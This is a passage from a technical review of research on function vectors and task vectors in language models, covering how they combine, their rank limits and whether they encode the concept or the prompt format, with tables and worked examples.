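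The sum scored poorly on antonyms and French. The vector extracted directly from last-antonym prompts scored only 2%, so GPT-J may not have a good single vector for that task, and the antonym result is weak evidence about addition. French is the only case where the sum scored lower than the extracted vector.

Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it use separate mechanisms, and that a summed vector can trigger one of each. This would explain the successes, but not why capitals work and French doesn't, since both tasks select a word and then transform it. All eight sums paired a selection with a transformation, so they don't show whether summing would also work for two transformations, such as translating a word and making it plural.

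Composing functions by adding their vectors is likely to cause problems, because the order of addition doesn't matter but the order in which functions are applied often does. Doubling 3 and then adding one gives 7, while adding one and then doubling gives 8, but the vectors for "double" and "add one" have the same sum in either order. Last-Capital avoids the problem because the capital of the last country is also the last item in the list of capitals. A general system for composing functions would need some way to mark the order, which plain addition lacks.

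*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) describes these results as evidence that function vectors can be recombined by simple analogies to trigger novel tasks. Calling the tasks novel is a little generous, since GPT-J could do all eight to some extent from demonstrations. The paper's own experiments recombine changes to a network's weights, so their success doesn't show that activations combine equally well.

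### Carrying an operation from numbers to letters

Subtracting First-Copy from First-Capital is supposed to isolate the change from one operation to another. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested whether a difference of this kind still works on other symbols. The test used Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the numbers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p, with both sequences wrapping round at the end. The prompts stated the operation instead of demonstrating it. For the number 3, the procedure was:

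1. Run the model on 3 with the instruction to give the next number, and again with the instruction to give the previous one. Subtract the first internal state from the second.
2. Run the model on the letter i with the instruction to give the next letter, which is j.
3. Add the difference to the model's state in this run, and see whether probability moves from j to h, the previous letter.

Each number was paired with the letter five places after its corresponding letter, so 3, which corresponds to d, was paired with i. This makes it harder for the difference to simply transfer an answer.

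Shan measured the shift as

R = (M after the addition − M for "next") / (M for "previous" − M for "next")

where M is the log probability of h minus that of j. An R of 1 means that the addition had the full effect of changing the instruction. The average was 0.55, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors of the same length. However, differences between the wrong pair of operations still scored about 0.29, so roughly half of the effect wasn't specific to going from "next" to "previous".

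This was the only one of 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations to pass both rounds of testing. Many of the others were never tested, because Shan tested transfer only where the model could already do the tasks reliably, which left 12 combinations in the first round and six in the second. But even with the same wording and symbols, the opposite change, from "previous" to "next", passed only the first round.

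The result shows that part of an operation can carry over between symbols, in one model and at two of its layers. It doesn't show that the model has one vector for "previous", since Shan calculated a new difference for every input. Shan also didn't test whether such differences add up when several are applied together.

### Negation in unseen sentences

A function should also work on new combinations of words. The antonym vector does this for single words, but negation in a sentence has more structure. In "I do not call customer service often", the word "not" negates "call customer service often", which is called its scope.

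In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) extracted function vectors and task vectors from prompts with ten demonstrations and tested them on sentences with different combinations of words. They used GPT-J and Qwen3 4B and counted only sentences that the model got right with demonstrations. Vectors for finding the negating word worked about 90% of the time in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3. Vectors for finding the scope of the negation worked 0% to 50% of the time, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the form of the answer.

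The success with negating words is weaker evidence than it looks. Always answering "not" would be right for 64.7% of the test sentences, while GPT-J got 62.0% and Qwen3 got 64.3% with ten demonstrations. The vector might therefore do little more than make "not" likely. Testing it only on sentences whose negating word is "no" or "n't" would show whether it does anything else.

The failure with scope is more informative, at least for Qwen3. When the answer was the full text of the scope, Qwen3 got 76.0% right with demonstrations, while a simple rule of giving the negating word and everything after it got 55.7%. Qwen3 had learned something about scope that the vectors reproduced at best about half the time. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that multi-word answers may be part of the difficulty. But in GPT-J, the vectors also had little effect when the answer was only the last word of the scope.

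### Demonstrations of several tasks in one prompt

Models can also blend tasks without a researcher adding any vectors. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, wrote prompts that mixed demonstrations of three or four tasks in random order, with 20 per task. One prompt showed sums with answers in numerals, English, French and Spanish, and ended with "91 + 83 →". Llama 3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%, about 98% in total.

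They called this task superposition and also found it in GPT-3.5 and Qwen 1.5 72B. The probabilities didn't always match the mix of demonstrations. Given equal numbers of demonstrations for a country's capital, its continent and its capitalised name, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital. Among Qwen 1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones generally matched the mix more closely.

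The Bayesian account, in which the model averages over possible tasks, predicts roughly this. The model doesn't need training on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to add a number from 0 to 9, with only one task in each training prompt. When they mixed demonstrations of "+2" and "+6", the model divided its probability between those two answers, roughly in proportion to the demonstrations. It didn't blend them into the midpoint, "+4", although it had learned that task too.

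More recent work shows how the blend might form. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured what each demonstration contributes to a function vector by letting the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query. They then fitted

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v is the function vector for the whole prompt, vᵢ is the vector from demonstration i alone, and the weights are the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma 2 2B, the fit explained at least 87.5% of the variation on average, and the rebuilt vector kept most of the original's effect on zero-shot prompts.

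The weights can depend on how informative each demonstration is. "Cut → cut" could show either the past tense or copying, while "go → went" rules out copying. In prompts with two ambiguous demonstrations for every clear one, the function-vector heads attended more to the clear ones. On one past-tense task with ten demonstrations, the clear ones received 32% of the attention when demonstrations couldn't attend to one another, and 61% when they could.

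The task vector is roughly a weighted sum of the demonstrations' contributions, and no single demonstration clearly dominates. Wang and colleagues note that the tasks might still compete in later layers.

### Moving gradually from one task to another

Hendel and colleagues replaced one task's vector with another's, which shows nothing about the points in between. Xiong and colleagues tested those points in Llama 3 8B by patching in

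v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂

for a range of values of λ between 0 and 1. One pair of tasks copied either the first or the second number in the query. The other translated a number into German or Italian.

At intermediate values of λ, the model gave some probability to both tasks' answers. But compared with prompts that mixed demonstrations in the same proportions, the probabilities followed λ less closely and irrelevant answers received more probability. On the translation tasks, irrelevant answers took a large share, although the German and Italian words were usually still the top two. Xiong and colleagues concluded that averaging vectors can produce superposition but doesn't fully explain it.

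These results are averages over 100 queries. The average could change smoothly even if the model switched abruptly on every query, as long as the switches happened at different values of λ.

An abrupt switch wouldn't prove that the model stores tasks as separate entries, either. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied vectors that make a model answer yes-or-no questions as a particular persona, such as a narcissist. They modelled the model's belief in the persona as

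log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

where adding the vector changes the prior odds and adding demonstrations changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose a persona starts at 1% and each increase in the vector's strength adds 2 to the log odds. The probability then goes from 1% to 7%, 36%, 80% and 97%. The steps are equal, but most of the change happens in the middle.

This model predicted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's behaviour at vector strengths not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. But Bigelow and colleagues varied the strength of one persona vector instead of moving between two task vectors, so the evidence is indirect.

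The clearest causal evidence comes from the small transformers in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. Yan, Yang and Zhong replaced the part of the model's state that represented the task with a random mixture of three task vectors, and the output moved towards the same mixture of the three tasks' predictions. For Markov chains, the divergence from this target mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. It was between 0.14 and 0.20 when they assigned the vectors to the wrong tasks. These results fit a gradual shift much better than a switch, but the researchers haven't repeated the intervention in a pretrained language model.

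In these small models, a mixture of two tasks is also an intermediate task. For example, one task was to predict rolls of a loaded die, and averaging the probabilities for two loaded dice gives the probabilities for a third. But a half-and-half mixture of German and Italian sometimes produces the German word and sometimes the Italian one, rather than something in between. After writing the first token, the model tends to continue with a single task, which Xiong and colleagues call generation collapse. So none of these experiments tests whether there are useful new programs between the stored ones, which is the more interesting part of Chollet's claim.

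No one appears to have published a detailed sweep between two task vectors in a recent language model, with each query tracked separately. The most useful tasks for this would have a real midpoint, such as "+2" and "+6". Halfway between their vectors, a model might add 4, divide its probability between the two original answers, or produce nonsense. The number code that Hu and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B Instruct suggests that the model might not cleanly add 4. In the part of the code that repeats every ten numbers, the midpoint between 2 and 6 is 4. In the part that repeats every five, 6 has the same value as 1, so the midpoint is 1.5, which is as far from 4 as a cycle of five allows.

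## How much of a task one vector can carry

Averaging the vectors for two tasks often gives a mixture of their answers. In their linear combination conjecture, Dong and colleagues propose that a single task vector is already an average of the demonstrations in its prompt, and that it acts like one demonstration when injected. If so, the vector should fail on any task that one demonstration can't convey, however many demonstrations were used to make it.

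### From one blended demonstration to a rank-one map

Dong and colleagues worked out the consequences for a simplified transformer with linear attention, which uses attention scores directly instead of converting them into weights that sum to 1. The model's task is linear regression. Each input x is a list of numbers and its output is y = Wx, where the matrix W changes from prompt to prompt. Given n separate demonstrations, one attention layer can predict the output for a new input x as

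ŷ = W′x, where W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

apart from a constant factor. Each term yᵢxᵢᵀ is a matrix that turns any input into a multiple of yᵢ, and the multiple is larger when the input resembles xᵢ. W′ is the model's estimate of W, and with enough varied demonstrations it can be a good one.

The prompts have a blank token between each input and output, in place of the arrow. Dong and colleagues proved that the training loss has critical points (settings where its gradient is zero) at which the first layer writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations into these blank tokens:

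x̄ = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and ȳ = β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ

This pair is the task vector. If an experimenter copies it into a prompt with no demonstrations, the later layers have only one example to work from, so the estimate becomes

W′ = ȳx̄ᵀ

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. This matrix has rank one because every output is a multiple of ȳ, so the query can change only the length and sign of the answer.

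A rank-one map can't swap two vectors x and y unless y = x or y = −x. To see why, write the map as W = abᵀ and suppose that it sends x to y and y back to x, where neither is zero:

y = Wx = (b · x)a and x = Wy = (b · y)a

Both are multiples of a, so y = kx for some number k. Then

x = Wy = kWx = ky = k²x

so k² = 1, and k is 1 or −1.

For example, let "a" be (1, 0) and "A" be (0, 1), and let the prompt demonstrate a → A and A → a. If the model keeps the two demonstrations separate, W′ is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the letters. If it blends them equally, x̄ and ȳ are both (½, ½), and every entry of W′ is ¼. W′ then maps both letters to (¼, ¼), which is equally close to "a" and "A".

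Negation escapes the problem. Suppose "A" were at (−1, 0) instead, and the blend were 70% of the first demonstration and 30% of the second. Then x̄ = (0.4, 0) and ȳ = (−0.4, 0), and W′ sends (1, 0) to (−0.16, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0.16, 0). The outputs are short but point the right way. (A blend of exactly half and half would cancel to zero.)

### Two-way tasks in LLaMA 7B

To test the prediction on a real model, Dong and colleagues combined ordinary tasks with their inverses. In a prompt such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to switch each letter to the other case. Every query still has one correct answer, unlike in prompts that mix several tasks. The vectors came from prompts with ten demonstrations, and these are some of the accuracies for LLaMA 7B:

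| Task | Vector, each direction separately | Demonstrations, both directions | Vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91%, 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense and gerund | 95%, 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Present and past tense | 91%, 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 78%, 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English and French | 84%, 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Antonyms | – | 83% | 73% |
| Copying a letter | – | 100% | 98% |

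Letter case gives the clearest result. The model converts case in both directions perfectly from demonstrations, and a vector can handle either direction alone, but the vector for both directions gives the correct answer only slightly more than half the time. It can produce the right letter but not reliably in the right case, much as in the two-dimensional example.

Results on the other tasks are harder to interpret because demonstrations often fail too. LLaMA 7B converts verbs to the past or present tense with at least 98% accuracy when the prompt shows only one direction, but with 52% accuracy when the prompt mixes them. The vector's 33% accuracy on the mixed task therefore partly reflects the model's own difficulty with it. The vector kept between 51% and 67% of the accuracy that demonstrations gave on the eight two-way tasks other than antonyms and copying, and 88% on antonyms.

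The letter-case result could have a simpler explanation than rank. Dong and colleagues took each vector from a prompt that ended in a query, such as "D →". At the arrow, the model may already have computed that this query needs a lower-case answer, so the vector would encode "to lower case" rather than "switch case". Copying that vector into a new prompt would then give the right answer when the new letter was also upper case, or about half the time. Sorting the results by whether the two queries had the same case would show whether this happened.

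### How far the linear theory applies

Decent evidence supports the blending half of the conjecture. Dong and colleagues measured which attention connections mattered most for a pretrained model's answer. At layer 12, the last arrow drew on all the demonstrated outputs, and inserting a task vector worked best at the next layer. When they altered one demonstration at a time, the later ones changed the vector more, as their theory predicts for models that can attend only to earlier tokens. The weighted sums that Wang and colleagues fitted to function vectors in Gemma 2 2B are also consistent with blending.

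The other half, that the vector then acts as a single demonstration, has weaker support. In the linear model, task vectors did about as well as one demonstration, but Dong and colleagues restricted this test to tasks in which W itself had rank one. For LLaMA 13B, they report figures that allow a more direct comparison:

| Type of task | One demonstration | Task vector, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
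| Factual knowledge | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| Letters and lists | 73.7% | 86.2% |
| Translation | 57.8% | 73.5% |
| Word forms and antonyms | 56.2% | 85.2% |
| Two-way tasks | 44.8% | 50.7% |

The vector matches one demonstration on factual knowledge and does far better on word forms. This is consistent with the conjecture that the vector acts like one demonstration, but only if that demonstration is unusually good, which is possible since a blend of ten examples may be more typical of the task than any one of them.

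Taken literally, the rank-one limit is also much too strict. If every output were a multiple of one vector, a task vector couldn't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", since these answers point in different directions. The real model does this 91% of the time. The letter's identity must come from somewhere else, presumably from the query and from what the model learned in training, so the vector needs to supply only the change of case. Once the theory allows for that, it no longer clearly predicts which tasks should fail. For example, switching case could be a reversal of sign along some "case" direction in the model, which a rank-one map could perform.

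Dong and colleagues acknowledge that linear attention and synthetic tasks may not capture how real models work. In their linear model, the vectors at the blank tokens don't improve ordinary predictions. They help only when training randomly deletes tokens, because they serve as backup copies of the demonstrations.

The explanation of the antonym result has similar problems. It links the result to the exception y = −x, as if "happy" and "sad" were negatives of each other. But opposites tend to occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings usually have a lot in common. Even if each pair were exact negatives, a rank-one map could reverse only one direction, and "hot" and "cold" presumably differ along a different direction from "big" and "small". It seems more likely that antonyms work because "the opposite of" is a symmetric relation, so the model needs only one procedure, whichever word of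 the pair it is given.

Under either explanation, antonyms are weaker evidence that function vectors are rich. Todd and colleagues' argument still rules out a constant offset, but a reversal of sign would also pass their test and is hardly more complicated. The two-way results suggest that antonyms were a lucky choice, because most other tasks that run in both directions would have given a much less impressive vector.

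Their vector for "next item" is better evidence. In GPT-J, it worked on cycles such as the days of the week. If a rank-one map sent each day to the next, every day would be a multiple of the same vector, and each step would multiply it by a constant k. Returning to the first day after seven steps would require k⁷ = 1, and the only real solution, k = 1, would make all seven days identical. So GPT-J's later layers aren't using the vector to apply a rank-one map to the names of the days.

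### Using several vectors

If one vector supplies too little information, several should help. Dong and colleagues replaced the state at every arrow in a prompt with a separate task vector, each from its own set of ten demonstrations, and compared this with replacing only the last arrow's. These are the results for two-way tasks in LLaMA 13B:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vectors | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at all arrows |
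|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The gains are consistent but small. In Pythia 12B they were all under one percentage point, which is less than the typical variation between runs. Five different vectors should allow a map of rank five, and a swap needs only rank two, so in theory the improvement should be bigger. Dong and colleagues think the earlier arrows matter less in real models because only the last one can attend to the whole prompt. That would explain the small gains, but it would also mean the experiment barely tests whether rank is the obstacle.

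Training a vector is a better way to find out how much it can hold. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers optimised a single vector of 4,096 entries to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct perform several tasks on an input, with no instructions in the prompt. Accuracy did not measurably fall as they increased the number of tasks to nine, the most they tried.

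Training also makes it easier to use vectors at positions other than the last token. When Yang and colleagues trained separate vectors for the last five tokens of the prompt, instead of one vector for the last token, average accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B rose by about three percentage points, to 86.4%. Doing the same with extracted function vectors lowered accuracy by about five points, to 31.9%. A trained vector at the fourth token of the prompt reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 2.7% for an extracted function vector.

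The limit therefore seems to lie more in what models write at the last token, or in how researchers extract it, than in what later layers can read. Training a vector to switch case would help test this. If it worked in both directions, later layers could perform a two-way task from a single vector, and the failure in LLaMA 7B would come from the vector the model had formed. A fixed vector might still be unsuitable for some tasks, since Kwon and colleagues got better results by adding a different vector for each query.

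### Task information at the answer tokens

Some tasks need many demonstrations because no single one determines the rule. "France → Paris" is enough to suggest capital cities, but "wkc → 0" fits many rules. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied tasks like the second in LLaMA 7B in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*. In their main task, the model reads a string of random letters and should answer 1 if the string has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. One demonstration raised the model's accuracy on capital cities from 0% to 70%, but on string length it needed more than seven to pass 80%.

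An ordinary task vector worked well for capitals and left the model near chance on string length. Zheng and colleagues then looked at the tokens that hold the demonstrated answers, because the last arrow seemed to draw mostly on these. They saved the internal state at each answer token and copied it to the matching position in a prompt whose demonstrations had random answers. The results below are for several rules of this type, where guessing would get about half right:

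| When the answer should be 1 | Correct demonstrations | Averaged task vector | States at the answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| String of a's and b's has more than five characters | 78% | 61% | 66% |
| String of mixed letters has more than five characters | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| Digit is 5 or more | 64% | 62% | 60% |
| Second number is at least as large as the first (16 demonstrations) | 71% | 56% | 61% |

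The figures support a weaker claim than Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that no task vector exists for these tasks and that each demonstration forms its own "rule vector" instead. The averaged task vector clearly carried some information about string length, and it did slightly better than the answer-token states on the digit task. The answer-token states recovered only part of what the correct demonstrations gave. LLaMA 7B was also not very good at any of these tasks, which leaves little room for differences between the methods. Still, on three of the four rules, more of the useful information was at the answer tokens than at the last arrow.

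In the capital-city task, copying the answer-token states also helped, but at earlier layers than the task vector did. This suggests that the model first stores what it learns from each demonstration at that demonstration's answer and later collects it at the last arrow. In the string-length task, Zheng and colleagues saw no sign of this later collection.

They also asked whether an answer token records only its own example, such as "three letters, 0". They found and removed the directions that encoded string length at those tokens. Accuracy hardly fell at layer 13, where copying the states had worked. They took this to mean that the states hold something more abstract than the example. That is a reasonable guess, but the method removes only information that lies along fixed directions, so the length could survive in another form.

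### A separate vector for each part of the output

Longer outputs raise a different problem, because the model has to do different things at different points. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) began by testing ordinary task vectors on a much wider range of tasks than earlier studies. They took 3,096 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset for training chatbots, and had Qwen models write at least 30 examples for each. They gave Llama 3 8B seven examples of a task and had another language model score its answers out of ten for format and for correctness.

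Even at the best layer, the average correctness score with a task vector was below 3. The vectors worked well for some tasks, such as rewriting sentences as commands, where the model turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water." But with the vector for labelling parts of speech, the model only repeated the sentence, although it labelled the words when given the examples. Scores for format were consistently higher than for correctness, so a vector often conveyed what kind of answer to give but not enough to get it right.

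They then examined one compound task in detail. Each prompt paired descriptions of cars with short structured records, such as

> {"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}

Tikhonov and colleagues compared the usual task vector, inserted at the arrow before the record, with a series of vectors taken from matching points inside the last demonstration's record. For example, they took the state just before "green" in the demonstration and inserted it just before the colour in the new record. The model then wrote "red", the colour of the new car, so the vector had carried something like "give the colour" rather than "green".

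These are the average probabilities that the model gave to the correct token, over 100 pairs of prompts:

| Token to predict | No vector | Task vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
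| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector at the arrow had almost no effect. The field-name results are weak evidence about tasks, because "color" follows the same punctuation in every demonstration and the inserted state may just have contained that word. The values are better evidence, since they differ from car to car and the model had to find them in the new description. The experiment covers only one compound task in one model, but a single vector at the arrow seems unlikely to guide the whole record.

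### Task representations that appear just in time

In newer models, Li and colleagues could identify the task from any formatting token but could generally transfer it only from the final colon. They call the transferable representations "just-in-time" because they appear immediately before the model needs them.

The two kinds of information overlap. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the task using only the tokens whose vectors mostly failed to transfer, then applied it to the final colon in Gemma 3 27B. The classifier was right every time, except on tasks such as reversing a list, where it scored 75%. The model therefore represents which task it is doing in much the same way throughout the prompt, but something further happens at the final colon that lets later layers act on that representation.

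The final colon doesn't always hold the whole task, either. In one set of prompts, each word needed a different operation, such as turning "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes". A vector from the final colon often produced only the first word correctly. When the same operation applied to every word, the vector's effect sometimes lasted for the whole answer.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model forms the later parts of a mixed task at the commas in its own answer. Inserting the final colon's vector at a comma produced the correct next item at most 0.4% of the time. Inserting the vector from the matching comma in a prompt with demonstrations raised this to between 20% and 46%, depending on the model, but the item after that was almost always wrong. These rates are lower than those for the same tasks alone, and they think the full representation of a later step may be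 spread over the colon and the comma.

They repeated the work with function vectors and got similar results in Qwen3, where the useful vectors were mostly at the final colon. In Gemma 3 they couldn't get function vectors to transfer at all, even though they chose the attention heads separately for each task and searched for the best layer. Ordinary task vectors worked in the same models, so they must have had compact task representations.

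Li and colleagues suspect that the function vector is too small to have an effect when added to Gemma 3's running vector, which grows as it passes through the layers, and that the model's rescaling of its components' outputs may contribute. A task vector avoids this problem because it replaces the existing state instead of adding to it. The result for Gemma 2 2B, where another group added a function vector at 25 times its extracted size, makes this explanation plausible. Adding the vector at a range of strengths in Gemma 3 would test it. Until someone does, the failure is stronger evidence about the extraction method than about how Gemma 3 represents tasks.

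### What each reading loses

For string length and the car records, no single value seems to hold the task. The general-computation reading therefore loses its neatest analogy, the function reference, which is a single value. Hendel and colleagues' account, in which the later layers use the demonstrations only through θ, may hold only for tasks that a model can summarise at one token.

However, a model can perform general computation without compressing the task into one vector. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain models, the circuit that worked on new chains was the counting circuit, which never compressed the sequence into a task vector. A language model that compares a new string with each demonstration might be doing something just as general. If so, function vectors would be evidence about easier, more familiar tasks, and supporters of the stored-program reading would need to find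 their best examples elsewhere.

The stored-program reading explains the car records more easily. Each field needs a familiar operation, such as finding a colour in a description, and the model could fetch that operation when it reaches the field. The text it has already written shows which field comes next. Letter case is also fairly easy to explain if the model has one program for each direction and uses the query to choose between them.

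String length fits the stored-program reading less well. If demonstrations only help the model find a program, we would expect the model to end up with a key for "more than five characters". Instead, much of the information seems to stay with the separate examples until the model answers. A defender could say that the key is spread over all the answer tokens, and Chollet never said it had to be one vector. But such a key might contain most of the information in the demonstrations, which would make it very hard to show experimentally that the model was looking up a rule rather than working one out.

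## Whether the vector represents the task or the form of the prompt

A prompt can ask for the opposite of "big" by giving pairs such as "hot → cold", by stating the task in words, or by offering four possible answers. If a function vector represents the function "opposite", all three prompts should produce much the same vector.

If a model needs one vector for opposites in open-ended questions and another for opposites in multiple choice, it has something more like two functions with the same name than one function reference. Chollet expects different wordings to lead to different but nearby programs, so completely unrelated vectors would fit an ordinary lookup table better than his continuous database.

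### One concept in three formats

Opiełka and colleagues compared function vectors across formats in two Llama 3.1 models (8B and 70B) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7B and 72B). They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, the past tense and plurals. Each concept appeared in three formats, with 50 prompts per combination:

- open-ended questions in English, such as "hairy", where the answer is a word
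- the same kind of question in French or Spanish
- multiple-choice questions in English, where the answer is the letter of one of four options

They measured similarity with the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For a given concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same question format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered different concepts. Cosine similarity is 1 when vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The answer letters in multiple-choice prompts didn't cause this grouping, because the vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer those questions with a word.

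The format clearly dominates these vectors. It doesn't follow that the part representing the concept changes with the format. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a concept part of length 1, all at right angles to one another:

| Prompts | Vector |
|---|---|
| Antonyms, open-ended | f₁ + c₁ |
| Plurals, open-ended | f₁ + c₂ |
| Antonyms, multiple choice | f₂ + c₁ |

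The first two vectors share the format part f₁ and have a cosine of 9/10, while the first and third share the concept part c₁ and have a cosine of only 1/10. To test whether format is masking a shared concept in this way, one could subtract the average vector for each format before comparing concepts.

There is some evidence that the vectors from multiple-choice and open-ended prompts share a part. Opiełka and colleagues took the average output of each attention head on multiple-choice prompts and patched it into open-ended English prompts with scrambled demonstrations. In Llama 3.1 70B, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average, so its multiple-choice output contained something that also helped the model answer open-ended prompts. When they patched open-ended outputs into multiple-choice prompts, the largest effect was 0.02.

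### Finding heads that represent the concept

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs depend on the concept and not on the format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares the pattern of similarities inside a system with the pattern one would expect if it represented a particular property. For each head, it works like this:

1. Run the model on all 1,050 prompts and save the head's output at the last token of each.
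2. Calculate the cosine between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Make a second list that gives each pair a 1 if the prompts share a concept and a 0 if they don't, whatever their formats.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists. This is high if the pairs with the same concept tend to have the highest cosines.

Here is an invented example with four prompts, which make six pairs:

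| Pair of prompts | Same concept? | Cosine in head A | Cosine in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Plural open-ended, plural multiple choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym multiple choice, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
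| Antonym multiple choice, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Head A scores 0.83, the maximum possible here because so many of the 1s and 0s are tied. Head B, which responds to format, scores −0.21.

The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. It is built in the same way as a function vector, but from different heads. The two selection methods shared none of their top five heads in any of the four models. Among their top 20, they shared one head in Llama 3.1 8B, none in Llama 3.1 70B, four in Qwen 2.5 7B and one in Qwen 2.5 72B. The full rankings are still related. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top 100s shared 28 heads, while two random selections would share about ten.

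Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept but kept some information about format. They varied less with format than function vectors did, as expected, since Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for that property. Representational similarity analysis, like a probe, can find information that the model never uses, so inserting the vectors is a better test.

### Steering the answer to "salty"

For this test, each prompt mixed three demonstrations of one concept with two of English-to-French translation, then gave a new word. With antonyms as the first concept and "salty" as the query, Llama 3.1 70B normally favoured French. It gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French word for salty, and 2% to "sweet". Opiełka and colleagues then added antonym vectors from each format and recorded which tokens gained the most probability:

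| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for sweet. So the function vector from French prompts carried a language as well as the idea of an opposite. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the answer towards French almost as strongly, which suggests a general signal for a foreign language. The multiple-choice vector mostly made the model start an answer in the multiple-choice format, a letter in brackets.

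The output language seems to come from the prompt rather than the concept vector. When the demonstrations in the prompt were in Spanish, a concept vector from English antonym prompts pushed the model towards Spanish opposites, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive).

On average, as in the "salty" example, function vectors had larger effects when the prompt matched the format they came from, while concept vectors had smaller effects that changed less between formats. The settings may have exaggerated this contrast. For the 70B model, the researchers used five heads and multiplied the vectors by ten, which would add a lot of format information if function vectors mostly encode format. Todd and colleagues had used up to 100 heads without scaling in a model of that size.

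Concept vectors are also much less able to start a task, and had very little effect on zero-shot prompts. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the experiment, reports zero-shot scores of 50% for function vectors and 14% for concept vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, and 58% and 2% in the 70B model. In that study, concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts also lost nearly all their effect on open-ended ones, so their stability across formats may depend on which heads are used to build them.

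In the mixed prompts, the demonstrations already include antonyms, so a concept vector only has to strengthen one of two tasks, whereas a zero-shot prompt has no demonstrated task for it to strengthen. Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. Concept-vector heads might detect the task and pass it on to the function-vector heads, which carry it out, or they might be a backup that the model hardly uses in ordinary runs. The two sets of heads are in similar layers, which fits the second explanation slightly better, because a head can only use the output of earlier layers.

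Disabling the concept-vector heads would help to distinguish between these explanations. If these heads detect the task, performance should drop even when the function-vector heads are intact. If they are a backup, performance should drop mainly when the function-vector heads are disabled too.

### Function vectors from written instructions

Multiple choice differs from an open-ended question in task as well as form, because the model has to compare the options and pick one. Comparing demonstrations with an instruction such as "Provide the capital city for the given country" is fairer, since both prompts require the same output in the same form.

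Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions. Todd and colleagues' method needs an uninformative version of each prompt, which they made by shuffling the labels of the examples. Instructions have no labels, so Davidson and colleagues used three substitutes: meaningless strings of tokens, unrelated text from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. They then ranked the heads in the usual way and used the top 20.

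They tested 50 tasks on 12 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. In the best models, adding the instruction vector raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. It worked better in models that had been through post-training, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. These are the results without any vectors for the four main models, with the number of heads that the two kinds of function vector share:

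| Model | Query alone | Written instructions | Ten demonstrations | Shared heads out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15% | 71% | 75% | 7 |
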